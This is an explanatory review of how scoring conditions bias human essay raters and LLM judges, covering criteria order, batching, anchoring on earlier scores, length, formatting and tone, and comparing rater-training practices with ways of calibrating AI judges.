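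A criterion's position in the rubric affected how important raters thought it was, how many of its descriptions they remembered, how much attention they paid to it and how severely they scored it. The effect was strongest in the outermost columns, though its size also depended on which criterion was there. A designer who puts the content criterion first out of habit may therefore give it extra influence.

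Kim, in *Effects of rating criteria order on the halo effect in L2 writing* (2020), tested whether the order of criteria also affects halo. To make halo easier to detect, Kim chose essays with uneven strengths. Four experienced teachers of English as a second language scored 33 essays on one criterion per session, with at least a week between sessions. Their order followed a balanced Latin square:

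| Teacher | First | Second | Third | Fourth |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Content | Organization | Language use | Vocabulary |
| 2 | Organization | Vocabulary | Content | Language use |
| 3 | Vocabulary | Language use | Organization | Content |
| 4 | Language use | Content | Vocabulary | Organization |

Each criterion appears once in every position and directly follows each of the others once. If position affects all four teachers in the same way, its effects balance out.

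Eleven newly trained Korean raters then scored 30 of the essays three times, with the criteria in a standard order (content, organization, vocabulary, language use), in reverse order and in random order. They saw one criterion at a time and couldn't go back. The average correlation between criteria was 0.76 in the standard order, 0.79 in reverse and 0.74 at random. A Rasch index of how clearly the raters distinguished the criteria was highest with random order (6.4, against 4.7 and 4.4 for the fixed orders). Kim suggests that both fixed orders put similar criteria next to each other, such as content and organization, so the impression from one carried over to the next.

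The advantage of random order is small, and other measures in the study don't support it. Halo reduces the variance among the four scores that a rater gives an essay, but this variance was highest in the standard order (0.66, compared with 0.59 in random order). For the four teachers, it was about 2.3. Their greater experience may explain part of the gap, but so may the week or more between scoring one criterion and the next. Separating the criteria in time may therefore reduce halo much more than shuffling them does.

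### What an AI judge can carry over

When an AI judge receives one answer in a fresh prompt, the preceding essays can't affect its score, because the model keeps no memory of earlier requests. It also doesn't tire or gain experience from scoring a thousand essays. If its scores change from one day to the next, the cause is something else, such as randomness in how it picks words or a software update.

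Servers often process several requests together, which slightly changes how the hardware rounds numbers and can change a judge's decisions. When Xie and Alanwar (2026), in *Judged in Company*, ran the same prompts one at a time instead, 0.5% to 2.1% of decisions changed. The judge never reads the other requests, so this effect is neither contrast nor assimilation.

Surrounding work can affect an AI judge's score only if it is in the prompt. Developers often put it there by having the judge score many answers in one prompt, so that they send the instructions only once.

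### Many answers in one prompt

Xie and Alanwar tested how much the grouping of items into batches affects a model's decisions. Five models with 4 to 9 billion parameters judged 2,000 items on each of three tasks in random batches of 25, then judged the same items again in new random batches. On two of the tasks, deciding whether social media comments were harmful and whether students' short answers were correct, 11% to 22% of decisions changed. Rewording the instructions or renaming the items' labels changed at most about 8%.

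One student correctly wrote that an organism's optimum condition lies within its range of tolerance. Qwen3-4B marked the answer correct when grading it alone, only partly correct in two batches, and correct in a third. It assigned a high probability to its verdict each time.

The effect was weaker in larger models and on easier tasks. Among four models with 14 to 32 billion parameters, new batches changed 6% to 15% of decisions on the same two tasks. On the third task, rating reviews by number of stars, new batches changed only 3% to 4% of the smaller models' decisions about whether a review deserved at least four stars. The study did not batch items this way with any of the leading commercial models.

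A normal accuracy check could easily miss the problem. The usual measure, AUROC, is the probability that a judge ranks a randomly chosen positive item above a negative one. Batching changed it by between −0.033 and +0.010 in the smaller models, because some items moved up and others moved down. A small change in the underlying scores can also change many decisions. If the scores from two batches follow a bivariate normal distribution with correlation ρ, and the cut-off is at the median, then:

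share of decisions that change = arccos(ρ) / π

A correlation of 0.99 still means that 4.5% of decisions change, and a correlation of 0.90 means 14%.

To find out how the other items in a batch affect a verdict, Xie and Alanwar stopped the models just before they wrote it and edited the preceding text. Replacing the earlier verdicts with those from another batch changed 7% to 23% of decisions. Replacing the texts of the other items but keeping their verdicts changed 9% to 26%. Both the other texts and the earlier verdicts therefore influence the models' decisions, two effects that are hard to separate in human raters.

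These figures don't show whether the effect is contrast or assimilation. Xie and Alanwar cite an experiment by Chen and colleagues (2024) that is closer to Hales and Tokar's. Chen's group placed relevant or irrelevant documents before the same target documents and found contrast in language models' relevance judgments. Batching can therefore produce a contrast effect like the one in human raters, though some of the changes may have other causes.

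Judging a batch in nine different orders and taking the majority vote still left 52% to 60% of the disagreements between batches, partly because shuffling changes the order of a batch but not which items are in it. Even when each item was judged in 15 random batches, the majority verdict differed from the verdict on the item alone in 8% to 18% of cases.

Xie and Alanwar recommend judging ambiguous items one at a time, which stops a student's mark from depending on whose answers share the prompt. But judging them singly isn't always more accurate. In four of the ten combinations of model and task, the 15-batch majority matched the human label more often than the single-item verdict did when the two disagreed.

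Scoring one answer per prompt also costs less than it used to, because many providers charge less for text they have recently processed. Suppose the instructions are 1,000 tokens long, each answer is 200 tokens, and repeated text costs a tenth of the normal price. Each answer scored separately then costs as much as 300 full-price tokens (100 + 200), compared with 240 per answer in a batch of 25 without the discount (1,000/25 + 200). These figures leave out the judge's output and the initial cost of storing the instructions.

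### A visible earlier score

A prompt can also include an earlier verdict on the same work. For example, a system may reject a draft, have another model revise it and return it to the judge with the old score attached. A second human rater who can see the first rater's mark is in a similar position. Paden (1986), in *The Potential Dual Effect of Context Effects and Score Level Effects*, proposed an index of the influence that both the earlier score and the surrounding essays have when an essay is reread.

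Anchoring is the influence of a previously seen number on a later estimate. In an experiment by Tversky and Kahneman, people watched a wheel of fortune stop at a number, then estimated what percentage of United Nations members were African countries. Those who saw 10 estimated 25%, and those who saw 65 estimated 45%.

In *Anchoring Bias in LLM-as-a-Judge Systems*, Kapetanovic, Altwlkany and colleagues (2026) had eight models score 20 texts from 0 to 5, with a pass mark of 4. One prompt gave no history, another described the text as a revision, and a third also gave an attempt number and an earlier score that the researchers chose at random from below the pass mark. The text was the same in all three prompts, so the history should not have changed the score.

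Seven of the eight models gave lower scores with the full history than with none. Claude Sonnet 4.5's scores fell by an average of 0.71 points and GPT-4.1's by 0.41, while Llama 3.3 70B's fell by only 0.03. The share of texts that passed dropped by 22 percentage points with Claude and 14 with GPT-4.1. All eight models are much weaker than the best models of late 2026.

It is less clear that the value of the earlier score caused the fall. If it did, an earlier score of 1.0 should lower the new score more than one of 3.9. On one piece of creative writing, the first digit of GPT-4.1's score was usually 5 without any history and 4 with it, whatever the earlier score was. Perhaps the statement that the text had already failed lowered the score. But on a summary, GPT-4.1's score rose by 0.27 points for each extra point in the earlier score, as anchoring would predict. Every earlier score in the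 study was a fail, so the results don't show whether a high one would raise the new score.

Telling GPT-4.1 to disregard the history stopped its score for the summary from following the earlier number, but the history still lowered the score by 0.46 points, compared with 0.43 without the warning. Asking for a step-by-step analysis increased the drop to 0.63 points.

The warning worked better when GPT-4.1 sorted business messages into three compliance categories. A wrong earlier label reduced accuracy from 76% to 68%, but with the warning, accuracy was 74% whether or not the label was included. Because of such differences, Kapetanovic and colleagues advise leaving irrelevant history out of the prompt where possible and testing any warning on the task it is meant for.

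### The order of scores and criteria in the prompt

A judge that sees one answer and no history still reads the rubric in some order. In *Am I More Pointwise or Pairwise?*, Xu, Hirasawa and colleagues (2026) treat the list of possible scores as a multiple-choice question, in which a model may favour options in certain positions. They tested six open-weight judges on four sets of texts.

Their method, balanced reordering, starts with the usual list of scores, 1-2-3-4-5, and moves the first score to the end to get 2-3-4-5-1. Repeating this gives five orders, and doing the same with the reversed list gives five more. Across all ten, each score appears exactly twice in every position. A judge that responds only to the descriptions should therefore choose each position 20% of the time, even if most of the answers deserve a 4.

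On a set of news summaries, Gemma 3 27B chose the last position 31% of the time and the first 12%. OpenAI's gpt-oss-20b favored the first position, choosing it 28% of the time and the last 17%, while the larger gpt-oss-120b was nearly neutral. Telling the judges to ignore the order of the options made almost no difference. Adding worked examples at both ends of the scale reduced the bias by about a third.

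Averaging a judge's scores over the ten orders balances out its preference for certain positions, because each score appears in the favoured positions equally often. Xu and colleagues compared these averages with scores from the usual order on prompts with four candidate answers each. Averaging changed the top-ranked answer on 15% to 41% of the prompts, depending on the judge and the dataset.

Position bias may not explain all of these changes. A judge that gives whole-number scores to candidates in one fixed order will often score two of them equally, and averaging over ten orders can break the tie. Even gpt-oss-120b, which had almost no position bias, changed its top answer on 21% to 38% of prompts.

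A better test is whether reordering brings the scores closer to human ratings. Reordering clearly improved the correlation with human ratings in eight of 12 combinations of judge and dataset, and never clearly reduced it. The largest gains, of 0.07 to 0.08, were for judges with a strong position bias. But Gemma 3 27B gained only 0.03 on the news summaries, where its bias was strongest, so a larger bias doesn't always mean a larger gain.

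Ten random orders worked about as well as the perfectly balanced set. Three of the balanced orders achieved 70% of the full gain, and five achieved 87%. Asking the judge ten times in the same order achieved only 8%, because at a temperature of zero it mostly gave the same answers.

The order of the criteria also matters when one prompt asks for several scores. Xu and colleagues rotated the criteria in the same way, using six for stories and four for summaries. In 58 of 60 tests, a criterion's average score depended on its position in the list. The gap between its highest-scoring and lowest-scoring positions averaged 0.2 to 0.5 points on a five-point scale, depending on the judge and dataset, and the largest gap was 0.8. Averaging scores over different orders clearly improved agreement with human ratings in half of the 12 combinations of judge and dataset.

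This closely resembles the effect in human raters. The judge can read its earlier scores while choosing the next, much as Kim's raters could remember theirs. But Xu and colleagues measured changes in average scores, not whether the scores became more alike, so their results don't show that order affects halo in AI judges. Scoring each criterion in a separate call avoids the problem because there is no list to reorder.

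The effect of score order has no such counterpart in the essay-scoring studies. Human raters normally see the levels in numerical order, and nobody in those studies shuffled them. The effect is more like AI judges' tendency to favour one of two answers because it comes first or second. Developers reduce that bias by running the comparison twice, swapping the answers the second time. Balanced reordering applies the same remedy to a list of five scores.

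## Handwriting, length and style

An essay's score can also depend on how the essay looks and sounds, regardless of what the rater read before it. To measure this, researchers keep the content fixed and change the presentation. For example, they copy out the same essay in good and poor handwriting, then compare the scores. The words are identical, so any difference beyond chance comes from the handwriting.

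James ran an early experiment on handwriting's effect on scores in 1927. Teachers scored four average compositions by high-school seniors, two in good handwriting and two in poor. Two months later they scored them again, after James had changed one from good handwriting to poor and another from poor to good. Legible papers scored nine points higher than less legible papers of similar quality.

Graham, Harris and Hebert (2011), in *It Is More Than Just the Message*, combined the results of 17 papers, nearly all of which used this design. They measured each effect in standard deviations of the scores:

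| Change to the essay | Experiments | Average effect on the score |
|---|---|---|
| Poor handwriting instead of good (school pupils) | 5 | −1.03 |
| Poor handwriting instead of good (college students) | 4 | −0.39 |
| Spelling errors | 5 | −0.38 |
| Grammar errors | 5 | −0.56 |
| Typed instead of handwritten | 7 | −0.48 |

The average effect across all nine handwriting experiments was −0.76. In most of the handwriting and spelling experiments, the raters were supposed to judge the content, so these are large effects for something irrelevant, but hardly any of those raters had training. The essays with poor spelling typically had errors in 3% to 13% of their words, and nobody tested whether one or two misspellings matter.

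The rows are also hard to compare. In many of the handwriting, spelling and grammar experiments, a large group of raters scored one or two compositions, so the standard deviation mostly reflects differences between raters. In the typing experiments, a few raters scored dozens of essays, so the standard deviation mostly reflects differences between pupils. The table therefore can't show that poor handwriting lowers a pupil's score twice as much as typing does.

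### Why typed essays scored lower

The last row is surprising, because print is easier to read than handwriting. In the best-known of these experiments, published in 1994, ETS researchers Powers, Fowles, Farnum and Ramsey had expected typed essays to score higher. According to Education Week (1994), 32 people taking a pilot test for prospective teachers each wrote one essay by hand and one on a computer. Professionals then typed the handwritten essays and copied the typed ones by hand, keeping every error. Trained readers who didn't know the study's purpose scored all the versions. The handwritten essays scored lower when typed, and the typed essays scored slightly higher when copied by hand.

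The researchers then repeated the experiment with new readers, who were trained to watch for the effect and apply the same criteria to both formats. They also double-spaced the typed essays to make them look longer. The gap shrank by about 25%, according to their earlier report for ETS, *Will They Think Less of My Handwritten Essay* (Farnum, Fowles and colleagues, 1992), but either change could have narrowed it. The researchers thought the remaining difference would rarely affect who was certified to teach.

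*Effects of Handwriting and Computer-Print on Composition Scores* (Russell and Tao, 2004) tested line spacing separately, using 172 essays by pupils in grades 4, 8 and 10. Handwritten versions scored 1.4 to 2.2 points higher than single-spaced typed ones, on a scale that ran to 20, and double-spacing the typed versions made no significant difference. Errors were easier to see in print. Two readers who marked mistakes in 30 essays found an average of 8.2 spelling errors in the typed versions and 4.7 in the handwritten ones. Raters also said they expected more polish from typed work and felt closer to a writer whose handwriting they could see.

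A second experiment, *The Influence of Computer-Print on Rater Scores* (Russell and Tao, 2004), tested ways to remove the effect. Raters who did not know about the effect gave 60 eighth-grade essays an average score of 15.30 when handwritten and 14.02 when typed. Correcting the spelling raised the typed average to 14.83. Printing the uncorrected text in a font that looks like handwriting raised it to 15.75, perhaps because raters expected less polish or because the font hid some of the errors.

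Four other raters had extra training. They reviewed the earlier research, scored sample essays in both formats, discussed the differences, and learned to keep a mental count of the errors they noticed. Their averages were 15.07 for handwriting and 15.22 for type, so the penalty disappeared. Four raters are too few to show that such training always works, but it did more than the warning in the ETS study.

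All these experiments date from a time when most pupils wrote by hand. Readers who now see typed work every day may no longer expect it to be polished. Powers and Farnum (1997), in *Effects of Mode of Presentation on Essay Scores*, again found a slight advantage for handwriting, but no difference in scores between essays read on paper and those read on a screen.

### Length and human scores

Length is harder to study this way, because lengthening an essay also changes its content. Most of the evidence from human scoring is therefore correlational. In *Construct Validity, Length, Score, and Time in Holistically Graded Writing Assessments*, Perelman compared data from College Board reports, another researcher's study and writing tests at MIT. When students had 25 minutes, length accounted for 40% to 60% of the variance in scores (a correlation of 0.63 to 0.77). With an hour it accounted for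 about 20% (a correlation of 0.45), and with 72 hours for 10% or less (a correlation of at most 0.32).

One explanation is that longer essays contain more. A pupil with three good reasons needs more words than a pupil with one, and in 25 minutes a fluent writer gets further. The other is that raters use length as a shortcut, especially late in a day of reading hundreds of similar essays. A correlation can't distinguish between these explanations. Suppose that scores depend on content, on length itself and on random error, all measured in standard deviations:

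score = a × content + b × length + error

correlation between score and length = a × c + b

Here c is the correlation between content and length. A study that reports only the correlation on the left leaves three unknowns on the right. Two invented groups of raters show how different the causes can be:

| | Raters reward only content | Raters also reward length |
|---|---|---|
| Weight of content (a) | 1 | 0.71 |
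| Weight of length (b) | 0 | 0.70 |
| Correlation between content and length (c) | 0.70 | 0 |
| **Correlation between score and length** | **0.70** | **0.70** |
| Effect of padding an essay by one standard deviation | none | +0.70 |

Only the last row differs in a way that an experiment could detect directly. A researcher would have to pad essays without improving them and check whether their scores rise.

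Perelman attributes the correlation between length and score to the short test. Students who have to write immediately about something they have never considered can do little except fill the page, and there is no word limit. This explanation is plausible, and it matters for scoring software that counts words. But longer assignments usually have a word limit, which by itself lowers the correlation because the essays vary less in length. In one set of untimed psychology essays with a limit of 1,250 words, length accounted for only 1.7% of the variance in grades. Those students also knew their subject, so the result doesn't show whether the word limit or their knowledge weakened the correlation.

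The same problem affects comparisons between people and AI judges. On essays from ASAP 2.0, Rangel and Davalos found a correlation of 0.73 between length and human scores, but a median of 0.42 for their 18 language models. Kucia and colleagues found a similar gap on that dataset and concluded that the model kept more strictly to the rubric's content criteria. That may be so, but a judge that overlooks good supporting detail, or scores with more random error, would also show a weaker correlation with length. On the ELLIPSE essays by English learners, length correlated more strongly with the model's scores (0.33) than with the human raters' scores (0.18).

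### Padding and formatting in AI judges

*Do Chatbot LLMs Talk Too Much?* (2026) describes early research, from 2023 and 2024, in which GPT-4, used as a judge, tended to choose the longer of two answers of similar quality. Researchers responded with a statistical correction that removes the estimated effect of length from a model's win rate.

Later experiments come closer to holding content fixed. In *Judging the Judges*, Soumik (2026) gave five judges 50 pairs, each with an answer and a version about 2.8 times as long, padded with elaboration but no new facts. Other pairs had the same content in plain prose and in markdown, the code for headings, bold text and bullet points. The scores below are the share of pairs in which the judge preferred the padded or formatted version, minus the share in which it preferred the other. A judge with no preference would score 0.

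| Judge | Padded over original | Markdown over plain prose |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | +0.40 | +0.76 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | +0.24 | +0.72 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | +0.44 | +0.40 |
| GPT-4o | −0.04 | +0.10 |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | −0.12 | +0.68 |

Three judges favoured padding. Claude slightly preferred shorter answers, but the net difference was six pairs and may be due to chance. All five judges favoured extra length when it was useful, choosing a full answer over a copy cut to about 40% of its length in 88% to 100% of cases. However, a language model wrote the padding, and some of what it added may have made the answers clearer.

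All five of these judges are old, and newer models may differ. *One Bias After Another* (2026) found opposite length preferences among reward models, which developers train to score answers for use in further training. Each model had to score a correct solution to a school mathematics problem above a wrong one. An older model based on DeBERTa did so 84% of the time when the correct solution was wordy and 50% when it was concise. Four newer models did better when the correct solution was concise, and the largest gap among them was 81% against 56%, for a model from the Allen Institute for AI. A developer who assumes that every judge favors long answers could therefore correct in the wrong direction.

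Matching the lengths of two answers is a common remedy for length bias, but it may change their content. In *Disentangling and Mitigating Biases in LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation of Summaries* (2026), four judges preferred the longer of two summaries in about 74% of the pairs they decided. The figure fell to 57% after the models revised their summaries to within 10% of a target length. The winning summaries had originally been only 13 or 14 words longer on average, but that is enough for another fact, so some of the original preference may have been deserved.

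Formatting is easier to isolate, because a list can be rewritten as a paragraph without losing any facts. In Soumik's experiment, four of the five AI judges chose markdown 73% to 97% of the time, while two people who compared 30 of the pairs chose it 57% of the time on average. Asking for a step-by-step analysis first reduced the preference from 0.76 to 0.60 in Gemini 2.5 Pro and from 0.68 to 0.49 in Claude, but much of it remained.

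People also reward formatting to some extent. *What Wins a Vote?* (2026) analysed 137,113 comparisons on a French website where users vote for the better of two chatbot answers. An answer with one standard deviation more bold text had 19% higher odds of winning, enough to raise a 50% chance to 54%. This estimate controls for which model wrote the answer and for other formatting, but answers with more bold text may also be better organized. Adjusting for formatting barely changed the overall model ranking, though it moved gpt-oss-120b from 37th place to 56th.

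### Confident tone and citations

*Style over Substance?* (Macharla Vasu, Joshi and colleagues, 2026) tested the effect of tone on scores. Claude Opus 5 rewrote 504 machine-learning papers in a confident style and a hedged style, and was told to leave the claims and evidence unchanged. Six language models then reviewed each version separately. All six scored the confident version higher more often than the hedged one. Claude Sonnet 4.6 scored the confident version higher for 40% of papers and the hedged version higher for 6%, with ties on the rest. The difference was smaller for GPT-5.5, at 20% and 8% respectively.

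These differences could decide whether a paper was accepted. With Sonnet 4.6, 21.0% of papers passed the acceptance threshold only in their confident version and 2.8% only in their hedged version. With GPT-5.5, the figures were 5.6% and 1.0%.

The effect seems to be mostly a penalty for hedging. All six models scored the hedged papers below the originals, but only GPT-5.5 and Gemma 3 scored the confident papers clearly above the originals. However, the hedged rewrites were stronger than the confident ones. Hedges rose from 1.5 to 13.6 per 1,000 words in the hedged versions, while words that stress certainty rose only from 1.9 to 3.2 in the confident versions. Hedges can also change a claim. "The method improves accuracy" is a stronger claim than "the method may improve accuracy", and an automatic check of factual consistency gave the hedged papers the lowest score of all the rewrites. Some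 of the penalty may therefore be a response to weaker claims.

The same researchers found no clear preference between English with features typical of native speakers and English with features typical of non-native ones. The rewrites contained no grammatical errors, so this result is weak evidence of how the models would treat writing that has them. Spelling may affect AI judges' marks less than people's. *Measuring What Matters -- or What's Convenient?* (2026) reports that one scoring system's marks changed noticeably only when more than 30% of the characters were wrong.

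Citations can make an answer look reliable even to a judge that can't open the sources. *On the Role of Citations in Preference Data* (Hou, Daumé and colleagues, 2026) examines 12,249 pairs of answers to scientific questions. Researchers who compared the answers tended to prefer those with more varied sources but fewer citations overall. Four language models favoured variety more strongly than the researchers did. These are correlations, and good answers may just use their sources better.

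In an experiment on 169 other pairs, Hou and colleagues corrupted the reference list of one answer in each pair but left its text unchanged. Changing the publication years or scrambling the words in the titles reduced the judges' preference for that answer by 6 to 20 percentage points. Attaching the web addresses to the wrong titles reduced it by only 2 to 4 points, even though a reader who tried to check a claim would land on the wrong paper. Wrong past years also reduced the preference more than impossible future years did, perhaps because they made the sources look out of date. The judges clearly reacted to the reference lists, but the size of their reactions poorly reflected how much each error would harm a reader.

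### When style belongs in the score

A preference for good style is a fault only if the assessment is not meant to measure style. *When LLM Essays Outscore Student Essays* (Park and Han, 2026) describes an assessment that was meant to measure it. Three students of Korean language and literature scored six essays by students and 24 by language models on a 100-point rubric with 16 criteria. The models' essays averaged 18.35 points more than the student essays, and spelling and a suitable level of formality accounted for 8.19 of those points.

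A test of written Korean should count those 8.19 points, because pupils are supposed to learn spelling and formality. They are irrelevant to who argues better, and without them the models' lead falls to about 10 points. Six student essays are too few to settle whether the models write better Korean or argue better.

Style is mostly separate from what a score for a medical answer is meant to measure. If two answers give the same correct dose and warnings, a judge of medical accuracy should score them equally, even if one has neat headings and the other has a spelling mistake. Presentation can still matter to a patient who has to find the dose quickly, so a rubric can score ease of use as a separate criterion and credit the headings there.

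Tone needs more care, because uncertainty is often part of the medical content. "This rash may be measles" and "this rash is measles" are different diagnoses. If the symptoms fit several illnesses, "may be" is more accurate, and a judge that favours confidence would pick the worse answer. In a persuasive essay, the same judge might reward a skill the test is meant to measure.

The remedy also depends on what the test is meant to measure. Soumik recommends putting all answers into the same format before judging them, or telling the judge to disregard formatting. That suits a comparison of medical answers, but it would remove part of what a test of document design is supposed to score. Software can't strip out padding or tone as easily as formatting. A developer can instead repeat James's experiment on the judge by rewriting a sample of answers without altering their claims and checking whether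 the scores change.

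## Training and monitoring raters, and preparing an AI judge

In Russell and Tao's small experiment, four raters stopped penalizing typed essays after they had practised on the same essays in both formats. Testing programmes also use training to reduce most of the other faults described so far. They keep checking raters during scoring because training rarely removes a fault completely. Most programmes train and check raters in roughly the same order.

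### Before scoring begins

Senior scorers first read many real responses and choose anchor essays, which show raters what each score looks like. ETS's *Best Practices for Constructed-Response Scoring* (2021) recommends that several experts agree on each anchor's score, and that the set include different ways of earning the same score as well as unusual responses, such as off-topic answers. Jonas's letter to the newspaper would make a useful anchor for level 2, because its correct layout and spelling might tempt a rater to score it higher.

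Anchors address differences in severity that arise when raters disagree about what a phrase like "adequate support" means. But carelessly chosen anchors can also bias raters. If every anchor at the top level is long, for example, raters may conclude that length earns the top score.

During training, the Texas Education Agency gives scorers anchors and practice essays with notes that explain each score. The Massachusetts Department of Elementary and Secondary Education has scorers answer the test question themselves before they score any responses, and has them discuss the results. Discussion reveals misunderstandings of the rubric and personal preferences that a rater may not have noticed.

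Raters then take a qualifying test, which should exclude anyone who still can't apply the rubric. For the American national assessment, NAEP, NCES's *Qualifying Sets* (2008) describes two sets of 10 to 12 papers with known scores. On items with four to six points, raters must match at least 70% of the scores exactly. The requirement rises to 80% for three-point items and 90% for two-point items, where exact matches are easier.

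A test of 20 papers lets some weak raters through. A rater who would match the experts on 60% of papers in the long run has a 25% chance of matching at least 14 of the 20, which is enough to pass. A second attempt on new papers raises the chance of passing to 44%. *Constructed-Response Scoring* (McClellan, 2010) describes a common procedure in which raters who fail get more training and one more attempt. Those who pass must requalify at the start of every shift, which helps to catch day-to-day changes in severity.

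### Checks during scoring

During scoring, raters regularly receive essays that experts have already scored, mixed in with the new ones. Raters don't know which essays these are, so they can't take special care over them. In one programme that ETS describes, which used experienced raters, about every 20th essay was a hidden check. In another, where people scored only occasionally, it was every 10th.

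Pre-scored essays can reveal a rater's severity, drift and central tendency, because the correct scores are known and cover the whole scale. But experts choose these essays as clear examples of each level, so a rater can score them accurately and still struggle with borderline work.

Supervisors also rescore a sample of each rater's essays and discuss any differences with the rater. If the differences persist, they can cancel all of the rater's scores, according to McClellan. The sample may be small. In the ETS programme with experienced raters, each supervisor oversaw 12 raters and had to rescore at least one or two essays from each in a session.

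A second reading shows whether two raters agree on ordinary essays, including borderline ones. It can catch a careless mistake or a large difference in severity, but not an error that both raters make, as when both raters in one pair on the German exam were severe. Software can also do the second reading. Zhang describes how ETS used scoring software to check human scores on the GRE, an admissions test for graduate schools. If the two scores differed too much, another person read the essay. Only human scores counted towards the result.

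Adjudication settles the disagreements that second readings reveal, usually by bringing in another rater. Measurement Inc.'s *The Quest for Consistency* points out a problem when only some essays get a second reading. If a programme rereads a quarter of them and corrects large disagreements, a pupil in that quarter who had an unusually strict rater may get a better score, while an equally unlucky pupil outside it keeps the low one. Rereading a sample is therefore a good way to monitor raters, but it corrects scores unevenly.

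Finally, raters may rescore essays from an earlier year to check whether the programme's standard has shifted. McClellan notes that a shift can be legitimate, especially in science. An answer about Pluto that was correct one year may be wrong after astronomers redefine "planet".

### What training achieves

The evidence suggests that training makes individual raters more consistent but leaves clear differences in severity. In *Using FACETS to model rater training effects*, Cushing Weigle (1998) had eight experienced and eight inexperienced raters on an English placement test at the University of California, Los Angeles, score overlapping subsets of 60 essays before and after training. At first, the inexperienced raters were stricter and less consistent than the experienced ones. Training narrowed the gap between the two groups and made most raters more consistent, but significant differences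 in severity remained.

Cushing Weigle concluded that training is better at making a rater's scores predictable than at making different raters give the same score. The results fit that conclusion, but severity and consistency are measured in different units, so their improvements are hard to compare exactly. All 16 raters had the training, so practice alone may explain some of the improvement.

Cushing Weigle had reached a similar view in 1994. According to *Rater Training for Scoring Rubrics*, that study found no improvement in agreement between raters, but Cushing Weigle argued that training can make each rater more self-consistent. Eckes cites other research in which differences in severity remained after training, and one study in which they lasted for three years.

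Greater consistency is still valuable because scores that are always one point too low, as Ben's were compared with Anna's, are easy to correct. If a rater is instead one point too strict on some essays and one point too lenient on others, the average is right but many pupils get the wrong score.

More evidence comes from job appraisal, in which supervisors or others rate employees' work. Woehr and Huffcutt's 1994 meta-analysis, *Rater training for performance appraisal*, compared four kinds of training. Rater error training teaches raters to recognize biases such as halo and leniency. Performance dimension training explains the qualities they will rate, and behavioural observation training helps them notice and remember what an employee did. Frame-of-reference training gives raters a shared standard. They rate examples of good and bad work, compare their ratings with experts' ratings, and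 discuss the differences, much as essay raters do with anchors and practice essays.

Frame-of-reference training improved accuracy by an average of 0.83 standard deviations in the 1994 meta-analysis, according to *Does effectiveness in performance appraisal improve with rater training?* (Rosales Sánchez, Díaz-Cabrera and Hernández-Fernaud, 2019). *Rater training revisited* (Roch, Woehr and colleagues, 2012), an update covering more than four times as many studies, reported an average improvement of 0.50. If accuracy follows a normal distribution, the average trained rater would be more accurate than about 80% of untrained raters with an improvement of 0.83, and about 69% with an improvement of 0.50.

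Roch and colleagues also found that the improvement depended on how they defined accuracy. One of the measures that improved most was Borman's differential accuracy, which is based on how closely a rater's scores correlate with the experts'. A correlation doesn't measure severity, so this result fits Cushing Weigle's finding that training doesn't eliminate differences in severity.

Rosales Sánchez and colleagues note that rater error training, which teaches raters about biases, reduces the influence of those biases but may also make ratings less accurate. For example, a rater who has learned to avoid the halo effect might give uneven scores to someone who really is equally good at everything. In the researchers' own experiment, 85 psychology students rated a filmed office worker. The students with error training knew more about biases, but the group that received all the types of training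 came closest to the experts' ratings of the worker's main tasks. Each group had fewer than 20 students.

These results from job appraisal may not transfer fully to essay scoring, because an appraiser often has to remember what an employee did days or weeks earlier, while an essay rater can reread the text. The results support practice with explained scores as a general method, but they can't show how much it would help essay raters.

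### Agreement and what raters stop noticing

Like a rubric, training can produce agreement by narrowing what raters pay attention to. If it teaches them all to count supporting reasons, their scores will move closer together whether or not the reasons are good. A rater who would have valued a pupil's original argument may then stop giving credit for it because the rubric doesn't cover it. Winsteps' *Brief Explanation of the theory behind Many-Facets Rasch Measurement (MFRM)* observes that essay programmes want raters to behave like scoring machines, while medical examiners behave more like independent experts.

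The main reply is that an essay usually gets only one or two readers, so pupils don't benefit from the full variety in what readers value, and their scores depend partly on which readers they happen to get. Also, research on frame-of-reference training measures both accuracy against expert ratings and agreement between raters.

This reply is strong on fairness but weaker on validity, because the experts who set the correct scores normally use the same rubric as the raters. If the rubric leaves out originality, both groups can ignore originality and still agree perfectly. Finding such a gap requires evidence from outside the scoring system, such as the ranking by paired comparisons that Humphry and Heldsinger used.

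### The same steps for an AI judge

Each step in a scoring session has a rough counterpart for AI judges:

| Step with human raters | Fault it targets | Counterpart for an AI judge |
|---|---|---|
| Anchor essays with explained scores | Different interpretations of the levels | Scored examples in the prompt |
| Discussion and retraining | Misunderstood or ambiguous criteria | Revising the rubric after disagreements |
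| Qualifying test | Inability to apply the rubric | A trial on a held-out set of human-scored essays |
| Hidden pre-scored essays and rescoring of old ones | Drift and changes in severity | A fixed model version, with a new check after any change |
| Second reading and adjudication | One rater's mistakes | A panel of judges, with people settling disagreements |

Human raters drift, so the checks with hidden essays have to continue throughout the session. For an AI judge, developers should fix the model version where the provider allows it, and repeat the human-scored check whenever the model, the prompt or the type of essay changes.

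The held-out set must stay separate from the essays that developers use as examples or consult when revising the rubric. If a developer keeps rewording a rubric until a judge agrees with the human scores on 100 essays, its agreement on those essays will overstate how well it does on new ones. The human scores also need to be good. *Using Evidence-Centered Design to Guide Prompt Engineering in Measurement* (2026) used 500 stories from each of grades 6, 7 and 8 as its benchmark. Two trained raters had scored every story in the larger pool these came from, with a quadratic weighted kappa of 0.94 to 0.96.

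Even a good held-out set can't show what a judge bases its scores on. Rangel and Davalos used 100 human-scored essays to convert word counts into scores from 1 to 6. On the remaining essays, those scores agreed with the human scores (kappa 0.688) more closely than any of the 18 open-weight models did without calibration, even though word counts can't distinguish a sound argument from a bad one.

### Testing scored examples and rubric changes

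Scored examples often help AI judges, but the size of the benefit varies between models. Scored examples gave Gemini 3 Flash a small gain in the *Autorubric* chemistry test. Rangel and Davalos cite earlier studies in which example essays improved agreement substantially, and another study in which more detailed rubrics often didn't.

In *Quantifying the Statistical Effect of Rubric Modifications on Human-Autorater Agreement*, Huynh, Shelby and colleagues (2026) tested both kinds of change with GPT-4o and Llama 3.1 70B. They measured agreement with Kendall's tau, which in its simplest form is the share of essay pairs that a judge and the human raters put in the same order, minus the share they put in opposite orders. Like correlation, it doesn't measure severity.

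The official rubrics for single overall scores came with 10 to 18 example essays. On a persuasive writing task, GPT-4o reached a tau of 0.437 with the full set and 0.387 with only three examples, one each of high, medium and low quality. On another task the difference was much smaller (0.695 against 0.687). The extra examples made little difference to Llama's result on the persuasive task (0.576 against 0.571). The comparison doesn't show how either model would do with no examples.

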